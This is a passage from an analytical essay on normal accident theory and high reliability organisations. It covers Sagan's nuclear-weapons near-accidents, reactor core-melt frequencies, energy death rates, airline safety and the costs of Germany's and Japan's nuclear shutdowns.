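One comparison does support the Berkeley view that organisation makes a difference. In 1987 the researchers predicted that the Soviet Navy, which was fitting out its first large carrier, would need several long training cycles to approach Western performance and would probably lose lives while training. That carrier, later named the *Admiral Kuznetsov*, lost two aircraft in about three weeks off Syria in 2016, both after trouble with its arresting cables. It also had worse equipment than Western carriers and its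 crews flew far less, so organisation was probably only part of the reason.

### Sagan's test: nuclear weapons

Much of the Berkeley work became widely known through a critic, the political scientist Scott Sagan. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he asked whether high reliability theory or normal accident theory better explained the history of American nuclear weapons. He drew these contrasting expectations from the two sets of writings.

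| Question | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Do leaders put safety first? | They can, and can persuade their staff to do the same | Safety competes with other goals |
| Do back-ups help? | Independent back-ups can make a system more reliable than its parts | Back-ups add complexity, hide faults and encourage risk-taking |
| Who should decide? | Well-trained people close to the danger | Complexity requires local decisions and tight coupling requires central ones |
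| Do organisations learn? | They learn from accidents, near-accidents and simulations | Blame, secrecy and poor reporting get in the way |

Sagan thought nuclear weapons were a hard test for Perrow's theory because the armed forces had strict discipline, plenty of money for back-ups and strong reasons to avoid an accidental war. No American weapon had exploded by accident with a nuclear yield. If high reliability theory applied to any organisation, it should have applied to the armed forces. Since there had been no accidental nuclear war to study, Sagan looked for near-accidents in declassified records and interviewed people who had served with the weapons.

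He found several from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Near midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring error made it sound the signal for interceptors armed with nuclear weapons to take off. The pilots believed a war had started, because commanders had told them there would be no practice alerts during the crisis. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

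Three days later, operators at a radar station in Moorestown, New Jersey, were running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba. A satellite came over the horizon at the same moment, and the operators confused the simulation with a real object. They reported that a missile would land near Tampa, Florida, within minutes. Other radars that could have shown the report was false were not working, and the office that normally warned the station about passing satellites was busy with other duties because of the crisis. Officers learned the warning was false only when nothing exploded.

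Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells a third case from the book. When American forces went on higher alert at the start of the crisis, an Atlas missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a test flight. The base put nuclear warheads on other missiles there, and on 26 October it launched the test missile as planned. If Soviet intelligence had known about the warheads, it could have mistaken the test for the start of an attack.

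All three cases involved unplanned connections: between a fence and a runway, between a training tape and a satellite, and between a routine test and an international crisis. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. He also found that people often learned little from these incidents because they misunderstood them, covered them up or had reputations to protect.

Sagan's evidence against high reliability theory is stronger than his evidence for Perrow's. His cases include a pilot, described as unstable, who deliberately turned on both arming switches for the nuclear bombs on his aircraft. This was an alarming safety failure, but it was one man's deliberate act, not a system accident. Sagan tested the two theories against each other, but carelessness, bad luck or poor leadership can make an organisation less safe than high reliability theory predicts without showing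 that its accidents are inevitable.

### When back-ups make things worse

Sagan's best evidence for Perrow's account of redundancy came from Thule, Greenland, where the United States had a radar to warn of Soviet missiles. If the radar fell silent, commanders needed to know whether it had broken down or the Soviet Union had destroyed it, so the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber, armed with four hydrogen bombs, circling nearby to check.

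In January 1968 cushions stowed near a heating vent in one of these bombers caught fire. The crew abandoned the aircraft, and it crashed onto the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan pointed out that if a nuclear explosion had destroyed the radar, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, just as they would in a Soviet attack. The bomber was a back-up meant to prevent false alarms, but its crash could have convinced commanders that an attack had begun.

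Thule also counts in favour of the engineers, because the bombs' designers had built them so that an accidental explosion of this kind should not start a nuclear one. Soon afterwards, the Air Force stopped flying routine alert missions with nuclear weapons aboard. This removed that particular danger while the Air Force kept the weapons, and Perrow would have called it a restriction.

Sagan developed the argument in a 2004 article in the journal *Risk Analysis* about guards at nuclear sites. He described three ways in which adding protection can backfire:

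- One of the added parts may damage the others, as when a guard helps thieves.
- People may take less care because they assume that somebody else will notice a problem.
- A system that seems safer may tempt its managers to take larger risks.

An invented example shows how the first of these can outweigh the benefit. Suppose each guard has an even chance of stopping an intruder, independently of the others, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupt. An intruder would get past ten honest guards about once in 1,000 attempts. Adding ninety more guards can reduce that risk only slightly, but it raises the chance that at least one guard is corrupt from 1 per cent to almost 10 per cent. If one corrupt guard can do serious damage, adding protection therefore helps up to a point and then does harm.

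Back-ups can still be useful. On the carriers, a team that set one arresting engine wrongly could not easily spoil the settings of the other three, whereas at Thule one crash could have disabled both the radar and the aircraft watching it. Safety engineers can often check for this difference before an accident by asking what else would stop working if a particular part failed.

### The exchange of 1994

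The *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published a debate about Sagan's book in 1994. Bourrier reports that La Porte, whose contribution was titled "A Strawman Speaks Up", denied that the two theories were competing and suggested that the Berkeley research could follow on from Perrow's work. Rochlin had already worried that the term "high reliability organisation" implied an absolute standard of safety, and thought "reliability-seeking" would have been a better description.

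Perrow, who called Sagan's book "extraordinary", rejected this attempt at reconciliation. He thought the two sides disagreed because the Berkeley researchers believed that hard work could make accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems extremely rare, while he believed accidents would still happen. He also suspected the researchers of having "gone native", meaning they had grown too close to the people they studied to judge them objectively. La Porte and Rochlin replied jointly, defending their work as an account of how these organisations operate rather than a promise that they would never fail.

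The charge of going native is plausible, since the Berkeley team depended on the Navy for access and thanked it as a "gracious host". Yet the same article criticised the shortened training and described the strain on the crew. Sagan's method had its own bias, because archives contain many reports of failures and few reports of the thousands of days when people noticed a fault and fixed it. The field researchers saw those ordinary days, but were unlikely to be aboard for a rare disaster.

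If, as La Porte answers, his group only described how some organisations work well under unusually favourable conditions, its findings no longer contradict Perrow. Bourrier stresses that the original idea applied only to organisations that society required to run almost without failure. Many companies that now use the label have not met that condition. A regulator can't assume that a private operator will run as reliably as an aircraft carrier's crew just because it has adopted the same vocabulary.

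### Safe, lucky or nearly neither

The two sides could read the near-accident in opposite ways. Those who trust the organisation will say the safeguards worked, because the interceptors at Volk Field never took off, while those who doubt it will say that one more piece of bad luck could have led to disaster.

Counting near-accidents does not settle how likely a disaster is. If an archive records 20 independent near-accidents in 40 years, none of which became a disaster, then by the 3/n rule used earlier for reactor-years, each could still have had as much as a 15 per cent chance of ending in disaster. With one near-accident every two years, the chance of a disaster could be as high as 7.5 per cent a year. But 40 years without a disaster gives the same limit without counting near-accidents at all. A long list of near-accidents is frightening, but it also shows that they usually end harmlessly.

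Investigators learn more by asking what stopped each incident and how many independent safeguards remained. In the NORAD false alarm of June 1980, independent satellites and radars gave officers a reliable check, which suggests that the system worked. At Volk Field, an officer in a car reached the runway in time to stop the interceptors from taking off. This was closer to luck, though even an interceptor in the air would not have started a war without further mistakes. At Moorestown, several checks had failed, but much more would have had to happen before a report of one missile led to an order to retaliate.

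These cases support Perrow's claim that unplanned interactions happen even in disciplined organisations with strong reasons to prevent them, but they do not show how likely an accidental war was. Sagan judged the risk "unacceptably high", a judgement that depends on his view of how many safeguards remained and how bad a nuclear war would be.

### Was Three Mile Island a system accident?

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, challenged Perrow's theory by disputing its account of the accident on which it was based. In *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999), he argued that the theory applies to very few accidents and that its main concepts are poorly defined. If nobody can measure complexity or coupling, an investigator can easily find both in any system that has just had an accident.

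Two years later, in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?*, Hopkins argued that it was not. He thought management failures, especially the failure to pass on information, were enough to explain the accident. The lost warnings from Davis-Besse clearly support him. So does the leak from a pressurizer valve, which had gone on for weeks before the accident. The leak kept the discharge pipe hot, so the operators did not take the pipe's high temperature as a warning when the relief valve stuck open. Bourrier reports that Hopkins came to doubt whether any accident could be a normal accident.

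Hopkins also thought his explanation protected the operators from unfair blame just as well as Perrow's did, because it held managers responsible. But hindsight can mislead people about managers too, since the important memo may stand out only after the accident. To show that good management would have prevented the accident, Hopkins would need a way to identify the important warnings beforehand. Later reporting systems make this easier but not certain.

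Hopkins criticised both Perrow and the research on high reliability organisations. Roberts cites a 2007 paper of his among the complaints that researchers have never agreed on what such an organisation is. She answers with a list of criteria that Rochlin drew up in 1993. Several of them describe what society demands of the organisation rather than how safe it is, so a plant could meet them and still have an accident soon afterwards.

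### Safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepted much of Perrow's description of system accidents. As *High reliability organizations* notes, she was more confident than he was that better engineering and organisation could prevent them. She, Karen Marais and Nicolas Dulac argued in 2006 that both sides had oversimplified the problem, particularly in their dispute about redundancy.

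Leveson's main point is that reliability and safety are different properties. A component is reliable if it does what its designers specified, but a system of reliable components can still be dangerous. NASA's *Mars Polar Lander* probably crashed in 1999 because sensors in its legs produced a false signal when the legs unfolded. The software registered this as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors and software behaved as their designs allowed, so duplicates would have produced the same error.

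She therefore treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when nobody, and no device, keeps the system within safe limits. Her method starts from the outcome that engineers want to prevent and works backwards:

1. Identify the dangerous states of the system, such as a reactor core without enough water.
2. List the actions that could produce them, including actions that come too late or stop too soon.
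3. Work out what the person or computer in control would have to believe in order to act that way.
4. Change the design so that the belief is correct or the action is impossible.

At Three Mile Island, the operators endangered the core by cutting back the injection pumps while it was losing water. An engineer could have found this danger without predicting the combination of faults that led to it, just by asking how operators could come to believe that the core had enough water when it did not.

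Perrow argued that failures can combine in endless ways, and he assumed that designers protect a plant by imagining failures and following each one forwards. The best answer to this argument is that designers can start from the few outcomes that matter. They can then see that the core needs a gauge without listing every way the water might be lost.

But engineers still have to think of the dangerous outcomes and know how the equipment will behave. The *Enterprise* controlled its aircraft landings very well and still hit a rock. A new gauge or automatic shutdown can also fail or interact with something else, so Leveson's method reduces surprises but doesn't show that none are left. Even a correct analysis won't help if a company ignores it because the change would cost too much.

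Perrow had moved some way towards this view in his 2001 encyclopedia entry, but he kept his central claim. In 2009 the journal *Human Relations* published an attempt to reconcile his theory with high reliability theory, and Perrow wrote a commentary on it. According to a rejoinder to that commentary, *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), he repeated that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high reliability practices, and implied that high reliability theory can't explain the class of accidents his own theory covers.

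This reply makes the theory hard to refute. Perrow can say that a well-run plant with no accidents hasn't run for long enough, and that any accident better management would have prevented wasn't a normal accident. The reply also narrows what the theory can support, because if most catastrophes are preventable, better-run organisations could move a technology a long way towards the safe side of his policy chart, even though some accidents remain inevitable.

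## What the accident record shows

Accident statistics avoid the dispute over what counts as a normal accident because they include accidents of every kind. Before Three Mile Island, the United States had accumulated about 500 reactor-years, most of them with smaller reactors, and these were too few to settle much. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* now puts the world total at more than 20,000 reactor-years in 36 countries. The association represents the industry, so its judgements of safety need more checking than this total does.

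### How often reactor cores melt

In 1985 the American nuclear regulator estimated at least an even chance of an accident worse than Three Mile Island by 2005. About 100 reactors ran in the United States over those twenty years, or 2,000 reactor-years in total, so even odds imply roughly one such accident per 2,900 reactor-years. No such accident happened there. Someone who in 1985 thought that rate and a negligible one equally likely should by 2005 have thought the negligible rate twice as likely. The American record alone could not settle which rate was right, and the two worst accidents happened in other countries.

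Researchers disagree about how many core melts have occurred worldwide. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) lists four at power reactors up to 2011: one near Dumfries in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. It counts the three meltdowns at Fukushima as one because a single tsunami caused them. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) lists eight. It leaves out Dumfries, counts each Fukushima reactor separately, and adds two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France, one of which melted only 50 kilograms of fuel, and one at Greifswald in East Germany. The International Atomic Energy Agency could settle such questions, but it publishes no historical list.

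| Count | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju, each Fukushima reactor separately | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,906 |
| Raju, Fukushima once | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,541 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| The industry's three "significant" accidents | 3 | about 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |

Fukushima should count as three events in an estimate of how likely a given reactor is to melt down, and as one in an estimate of how often the world will face a nuclear disaster.

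Chance adds more uncertainty to the estimated rate than the choice of accident list does. Rose and Sweeting had only four events to count, so their 95 per cent confidence interval runs from one core melt in 1,442 reactor-years to one in 13,548. According to GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, 415 reactors are now operating. At Rose and Sweeting's central rate, these reactors would have a core melt about every nine years, but the interval extends from every three and a half years to every 33.

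No power reactor core has melted since 2011. At Rose and Sweeting's rate, we would expect about 1.4 core melts in the roughly 5,000 reactor-years since then, with about a 24 per cent chance of seeing none, so the absence of melts doesn't show that reactors have become safer. Adding those years to the record lowers the estimated rate to about one melt per 5,000 reactor-years.

Some published forecasts of nuclear accidents look contradictory because they concern different events. In *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, Ha-Duong and Journé (2014) put the chance of a "major accident" in a random five-year period at 14 per cent, or about one every 33 years. By "major" they meant level 7, the top of the international scale, which only Chernobyl and Fukushima have reached. For accidents at level 4 or above, the chance rose to 67 per cent.

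### Why engineers calculated much lower rates

Engineers also estimate the risk without waiting for accidents. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they list the sequences of failures that could damage the core, estimate how often each part fails, and combine the figures. The first large American study, in 1975, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Makers of newer designs claim far lower rates. Raju reports claims of about 1 in 1.4 million for Areva's EPR, 1 in 2 million for Westinghouse's AP1000, and 1 in 10 million for a Russian design built in India.

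Engineers get such small figures by multiplying the failure probabilities of separate systems. In 1966 General Electric reasoned that each of three major subsystems would fail once in a hundred years, so all three would fail together once in a million years. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. Raju applies the same reasoning to the 13 back-up diesel generators at the Fukushima complex, twelve of which the tsunami disabled at once. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, the chance of exactly twelve failing that year would be about 1 in 100 billion.

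If the true rate were 1 in 10 million, the world's reactors would be expected to have had about 0.0015 core melts by the end of 2012. Raju concluded that the accident record almost completely rules out such low rates, even allowing for large improvements in safety over time.

His calculation is sound for the reactors that produced the record, but the makers claimed these rates for new designs. The first EPRs and AP1000s started up only in 2018 and have run for too short a time to confirm or refute a rate of one in a million. The 1975 study is a fairer test because it dealt with reactors of the time. Its rate of 1 in 20,000 is about five times lower than Rose and Sweeting's central estimate and falls outside their range, which does include the American regulator's design target of 1 in 10,000. The calculations were therefore too optimistic about the older reactors, as Perrow would have expected,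 though by much less than a factor of a thousand.

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) concluded that the gap was larger for the most expensive accidents, and that analysts had underestimated the frequency of those costing more than a billion dollars by a factor of about 100.

### Whether the industry has learned

Core melts are too rare to show a trend, so Rose and Sweeting also looked at lesser accidents. They tested two lists separately. The first, from *The Guardian*, had 16 power-reactor accidents at level 2 or higher on the international scale, and the rate stayed near 1 per 1,000 reactor-years with no sign of learning. On the second, a much longer list compiled by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, the rate fell from 10 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4 per 1,000 in 2010, while operating experience grew more than 150-fold.

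Neither list is complete. Sovacool's includes 54 accidents in the United States, well over three times as many as expected from the rate in other countries. American plants may have been less safe, or American regulators and newspapers may have reported more of their accidents. If reporting improved everywhere over time, the true accident rate fell faster than the lists suggest.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, used a larger database and measured each accident by its cost. They found that the rate of accidents costing more than $20 million had fallen since the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl, and then levelled off at about 3 per 1,000 reactor-years, or a little over one accident a year worldwide.

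After Three Mile Island, the median cost of an accident also fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the most expensive accidents became more extreme. In a 2015 preprint of the study, Wheatley and colleagues suggested that better safety systems may suppress small accidents but lead to occasional huge ones. They also said that operators reporting more of the small accidents could explain part of the change. The evidence can't distinguish between these two explanations.

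### When one accident outweighs the rest

Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 accidents in the database combined. An average cost calculated from these accidents is unstable, because another disaster could raise it sharply.

Wheatley and colleagues describe the costs with a Pareto distribution, a formula for quantities in which a few huge values dominate. The chance that an accident costs more than x is

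(x / u)^(−α)

where u is the smallest cost considered and α sets how quickly large accidents become rare. They estimated α at 0.5 to 0.6. At 0.55, an accident that costs at least ten times as much is still 28 per cent as likely. Cost grows faster than probability shrinks, so the largest accidents contribute most to the average, and if α is below 1 and nothing limits the cost, the average is infinite.

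The cost of a single accident must have a limit, since the world contains only so much property, but nobody knows what it is. The preprint puts the expected loss at $1.5 billion a year if no accident could cost more than Fukushima, and at $5.5 billion if one could cost up to ten times as much.

The published forecasts are correspondingly imprecise. The 2017 article gives a 50 per cent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, and the same chance of one as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 to 20 years. The preprint put the Fukushima figure at 50 years and reported "tremendous estimation uncertainty". Both versions left out any improvements made after Fukushima.

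One finding resembles Perrow's idea of tight coupling. In the preprint's ranking of accidents by radiation released, four were larger than the pattern of smaller releases predicted: Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1957 Kyshtym explosion at a Soviet plutonium plant. Wheatley and colleagues call such outliers "dragon-kings" and suggest that, beyond a certain point, one failure sets off another until nobody can control the accident. The evidence is weak, because the statistical test used only 15 accidents and its result was only just significant.

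### Deaths per unit of electricity

Most comparisons of energy sources use deaths rather than money, which is an awkward measure of a disaster. The best-known figures come from Hannah Ritchie's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*, on Our World in Data. She gives deaths per terawatt-hour, roughly the electricity that 150,000 Europeans use in a year. The figures include deaths from accidents and air pollution but not from climate change.

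| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Biomass | 4.6 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure depends on which deaths one counts. Ritchie attributes 433 deaths to Chernobyl and 2,314 to Fukushima. Radiation caused only one of the Fukushima deaths, that of a worker whose lung cancer the Japanese government accepted as work-related in 2018. The rest resulted from the evacuation, which moved frail patients out of hospitals and care homes and put many people under severe stress. The World Nuclear Association says that Fukushima caused no deaths from radioactivity, which conflicts with the government's decision about the worker and leaves out the deaths from the evacuation.

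The deaths from Chernobyl are harder to count. About 30 people died within months, nearly all of them workers and firefighters with radiation sickness. Most of the later deaths would be from cancer among the millions of people who received small doses, and doctors cannot distinguish these cancers from those with other causes. Researchers estimate the deaths by assuming that risk is proportional to dose, with no safe level. On that assumption, the World Health Organization projected up to 4,000 deaths among the most exposed groups, and Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues (2006) projected about 16,000 across Europe by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000.

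Using 16,000 deaths instead of 433 raises the nuclear death rate to about 0.19. That is several times the rate for wind and solar power, but coal's rate is still about 130 times higher than nuclear's. Death rates also leave out nonfatal harm. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* reports a United Nations committee's finding that radiation from Chernobyl caused about 5,000 thyroid cancers among people who were under 18 at the time. Most patients survive this cancer, so it barely affects the death rate.

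Perrow could reply that such averages describe only the catastrophes that have already happened. Hydropower supports that reply. In 1975 the Banqiao dam in China collapsed in a typhoon, killing 171,000 people by Ritchie's figures. Without that one disaster, hydropower's rate would be about 0.04, the same as wind. A comparison of energy sources made a month before the collapse would have made dams look about thirty times safer than they do now.

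Nuclear plants had generated about 97,000 terawatt-hours by 2021. An accident would have had to kill about 270,000 people to raise nuclear power's death rate per terawatt-hour to that of gas, and about 2.4 million to raise it to that of coal, far more than even high estimates for Chernobyl. The margin between nuclear power and wind or solar is tiny, since one more accident with 5,000 deaths would raise the nuclear rate to about 0.08 deaths per terawatt-hour. Rare catastrophes could therefore easily change the choice between nuclear power and renewables, but they would be unlikely to change the choice between nuclear power and coal unless someone gives mass deaths or the loss of whole towns much more weight than the same number of scattered deaths.

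### A test in oil refineries

The figures above do not compare more complex systems with simpler ones, so they do not test whether complexity causes accidents. Frederick Wolf made that comparison for American oil refineries in a 2001 article in *Production and Operations Management*. He built an index of complexity from the processing units in each refinery and the variables that operators had to control, and compared it with the hazardous releases the refineries had reported. The more complex refineries had more releases.

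The result matters because Perrow's theory could have failed this test and because Wolf measured complexity, which Perrow had left to judgement. But it supports only part of the theory. Most chemical releases have ordinary causes, such as a worn seal. A refinery with more units has more seals, so complexity might predict releases even if failures never interacted. Refineries also differ less in coupling than in complexity, since nearly all of them run continuously. A count of releases can't show whether complex plants also have more of the rare accidents that kill people outside the plant.

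Reactors provide a rough test of the opposite idea, that safety depends on organisation. If accidents depended only on the type of reactor, regions with similar reactors should have similar accident rates. In the preprint, Wheatley and colleagues found that the rate of costly accidents differed between regions by up to a factor of three. Better management may explain some of this, but so may different designs and uneven reporting.

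### Disasters that Perrow blamed on managers

In the afterword to the second edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow denied that Bhopal, *Challenger* or Chernobyl was a system accident, although these were the most famous disasters of the 1980s and had seemed to confirm the book soon after it appeared. He thought the people in charge had not tried hard enough to be safe.

The 1985 Columbia review of *Normal Accidents* collected early reports of what went wrong in the Bhopal gas leak. Workers ignored rising pressure in the gas tanks, and a supervisor who heard of the leak put off investigating until after his tea break. The scrubber meant to neutralise escaping gas could not handle the pressure. A curtain of water reached 100 feet, but the gas drifted about 30 feet higher. The company had provided buses to evacuate the neighbours, but everyone forgot them. An inspector could have found most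 of these weaknesses one at a time.

*Challenger* broke up in 1986 because cold had stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the rocket argued against it, but their managers overruled them. One part failed and the consequences followed in order, so this was a component failure accident. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had not knowingly gambled, because they and the engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights and gradually come to accept them as normal.

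Chernobyl fits Perrow's description less well. During the test in April 1986, the operators let the power fall too low and withdrew most of the control rods to raise it. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods' graphite tips entered first, pushing water out of the bottom of the core and briefly increasing the reaction there. The shutdown system thus helped to destroy the reactor. This looks like an unplanned interaction that nobody in the control room could understand in time, but Soviet specialists had noticed the effect at a plant in Lithuania in 1983 and had not properly warned the operators. As with the memos about Davis-Besse, people elsewhere knew about the danger, so whether the accident was "unanticipated" depends on whether one counts only what the operators knew.

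Fukushima raises the same difficulty. The back-up generators failed together because many of them stood where one flood could reach them, which Perrow's theory explains well. But in 2008 the plant owner's engineers calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, nearly three times the height the plant was designed for, and the company delayed acting on the estimate.

If Perrow classified these cases correctly, his theory explains very few catastrophes. Three Mile Island is the only well-known reactor meltdown that he consistently treated as a system accident, and Hopkins disputes even that classification. One case in 20,000 reactor-years is weak evidence that such accidents are the main danger of nuclear power.

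Perrow's policy conclusion is weakened less, since his chart counts preventable accidents too. He could replace his first premise with a plainer one, that over several decades and in dozens of countries some hazardous plants will have bad managers. This premise is easier to believe than the original and covers more technologies. Observed accident rates already include accidents caused by bad management, so a government can decide whether to keep its reactors without settling how to classify the accidents.

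But the plainer premise weakens Perrow's case for abandonment, because it leaves good regulation as a possible remedy. A country with good regulators can reasonably claim that its risk is lower than the world average, and critics of that claim have to show that its regulators are not that good or will not stay that good.

### Why airliners became safe

Airliners are a harder case for the theory because Perrow put aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, and they have since become very safe. According to the Columbia review, he thought airlines had failed to improve even though they were "uniquely favored" to invest in safety, since their profits depended on it. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), calculated the risk that a passenger boarding a flight would die in a crash or an attack.

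| Years | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk was already falling when Perrow wrote, and it is now about 39 times lower than in the first period. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. Deadly crashes still happen, such as the Air India crash that killed 260 people in June 2025. Accidents in such systems may well be inevitable, as Perrow said, but the airlines have shown that they can become very rare.

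John Downer, who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, accepts that this needs explaining. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), he starts from regulators' requirement that a critical system on an airliner fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. No test can confirm such a figure, because by the 3/n rule a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure. Calculations can't confirm it either, because they rely on assumptions about how materials and people behave, some of which will be wrong.

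Downer calls accidents that result from such a mistake "rational accidents", because the engineers had good reasons for what they believed. His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. In 1988 a large part of this Boeing 737's roof tore off in flight, and a flight attendant was swept out. The designers had expected any crack to stay small enough for the pressure to escape safely, but many tiny fatigue cracks had joined up in this aircraft, which had made nearly 90,000 flights.

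Such an accident can happen without complexity or tight coupling, so in this respect Downer is more pessimistic than Perrow. But engineers learn something from it that they can use again, whereas Perrow expected them to learn much less from system accidents. After the Aloha accident, airlines and regulators changed how they inspected and maintained ageing aircraft.

On Downer's account, airliners became safe because the industry has repeated this process for decades. Aircraft make tens of millions of flights a year, and investigators study every serious accident. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so lessons from an old model still apply to the next one. By contrast, Concorde was a radical design that made fewer than 100,000 flights. Its first fatal crash, in 2000, turned its accident record from one of the best into one of the worst.

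The Boeing 737 MAX shows how easily a manufacturer can undermine the method. Boeing added software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Regulators then grounded the aircraft for more than a year and a half, and Boeing changed the software.

Downer thinks nuclear power can't become reliable in the same way, because the world has only a few hundred reactors, of many designs, and the public would not tolerate as many meltdowns as engineers would need to learn from. Rose and Sweeting's figures fit this view, since the accident rate in the longer list fell by a factor of only 2.5 in nearly fifty years. But engineers can also learn from minor incidents, which are far more common, and could build more reactors to the same design, as France has done more than most countries. Sharing a design makes lessons easier to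 share, but it also spreads defects. In 2022 the French operator had to keep about a dozen reactors shut while it looked for cracks in similar pipes.

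## What happened where technologies were given up or banned

If the nuclear industry can't learn from its accidents as quickly as airlines have, a government may prefer to close its reactors. Perrow assumed that society could do without the technologies he wanted to abandon, and that a decision to abandon them would last. Several countries have since given up reactors, one has dismantled its nuclear weapons, and biologists have twice agreed to hold back from experiments they thought too dangerous.

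### Germany's exit

Germany had 17 reactors when the Fukushima accident began in March 2011. The government closed eight within months and told the owners of the other nine to close them by the end of 2022. An energy crisis caused by Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last three closures until April 2023.

The best-known estimate of what Germany's nuclear phase-out cost comes from the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha. Their 2022 paper, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, examined the years in which Germany shut more than half of its nuclear capacity. They used hourly records and machine learning to estimate how much each power plant would have produced if the closed reactors had kept running, and attributed the difference between that estimate and actual production to the phase-out. A simple comparison of pollution before and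 after 2011 would not have isolated the phase-out's effect, because fuel prices, demand and the supply of wind and solar power changed too.

Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The economists put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version of the study, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70 per cent of it from 1,100 additional deaths. These figures imply a value of at least $7.6 million per death. The published range is well below the earlier figure, so the result depends heavily on how analysts model pollution and value the deaths.

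Jarvis and his co-authors concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. A rough calculation supports them. Ten of the 17 reactors had closed by the end of 2017. At Rose and Sweeting's central rate of one core melt per 3,700 reactor-years, ten reactors would have a core melt about once in 370 years. To justify spending €3 billion to €8 billion a year to avoid this, a core melt would have to cost €1.1 trillion to €3 trillion. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of Fukushima at ¥21.5 trillion, then about €175 billion.

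An accident in Germany could cost more than Fukushima, where the wind carried most of the fallout over the Pacific. If the meltdown rate were at the top of Rose and Sweeting's range and the phase-out's cost at the bottom of its range, an accident about two and a half times as expensive as Fukushima would be enough to justify that cost. Someone who expects such an accident, or who thinks money is a poor measure of the loss of a town, can still defend the decision, but with assumptions close to the pessimistic end of the evidence.

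A better objection is to the economists' assumption that Germany would have built the same amount of wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors. The same political movement campaigned for renewables and against nuclear power, and a government that kept its reactors might have felt less need to subsidise renewables. In that case, some of the coal would have been burned anyway, and the study overstates the cost of the phase-out.

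Germany could also have closed its coal plants before its reactors. The study therefore measures the cost of leaving nuclear power while coal could still replace it, and that cost should shrink as cleaner sources grow. Coal-fired generation in Germany fell sharply in 2023, the year the last reactors closed, because demand was weak and the country imported more electricity.

Wind and solar power are still poor substitutes for nuclear power on dark, windless winter days. Mondaq's *Rethinking Nuclear*, a survey of the industry's revival, describes one such spell in December 2024, when the next-day price of German electricity reached €936 per megawatt-hour, an eighteen-year high. Sweden's energy minister blamed Germany's closed reactors for high prices in her own country. A brief spike is little evidence of the cost over a year, but it shows that neighbours can pay for part of one country's nuclear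 exit.

### Japan's shutdown

After Fukushima, Japan's other reactors stopped one by one for routine inspections, and regulators and local governments were slow to let them restart. None ran from September 2013 to August 2015, although Japan never decided to give up nuclear power permanently. Utilities burned more imported fossil fuel and charged their customers more.

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated how many people died because they could no longer afford to heat their homes properly. Some of Japan's regional utilities had relied on nuclear power much more than others, so electricity prices rose by different amounts across the country, and by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. The economists used these differences to estimate how higher prices changed electricity use in 21 large cities, and then how using less electricity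 changed the effect of cold weather on death rates.

They attributed at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. The 21 cities held 28 per cent of Japan's population, so the same rate across the whole country would mean about 4,600 deaths. In a summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, they compared this with 1,232 deaths from the Fukushima evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. They concluded that the shutdown had probably killed more people than the accident.

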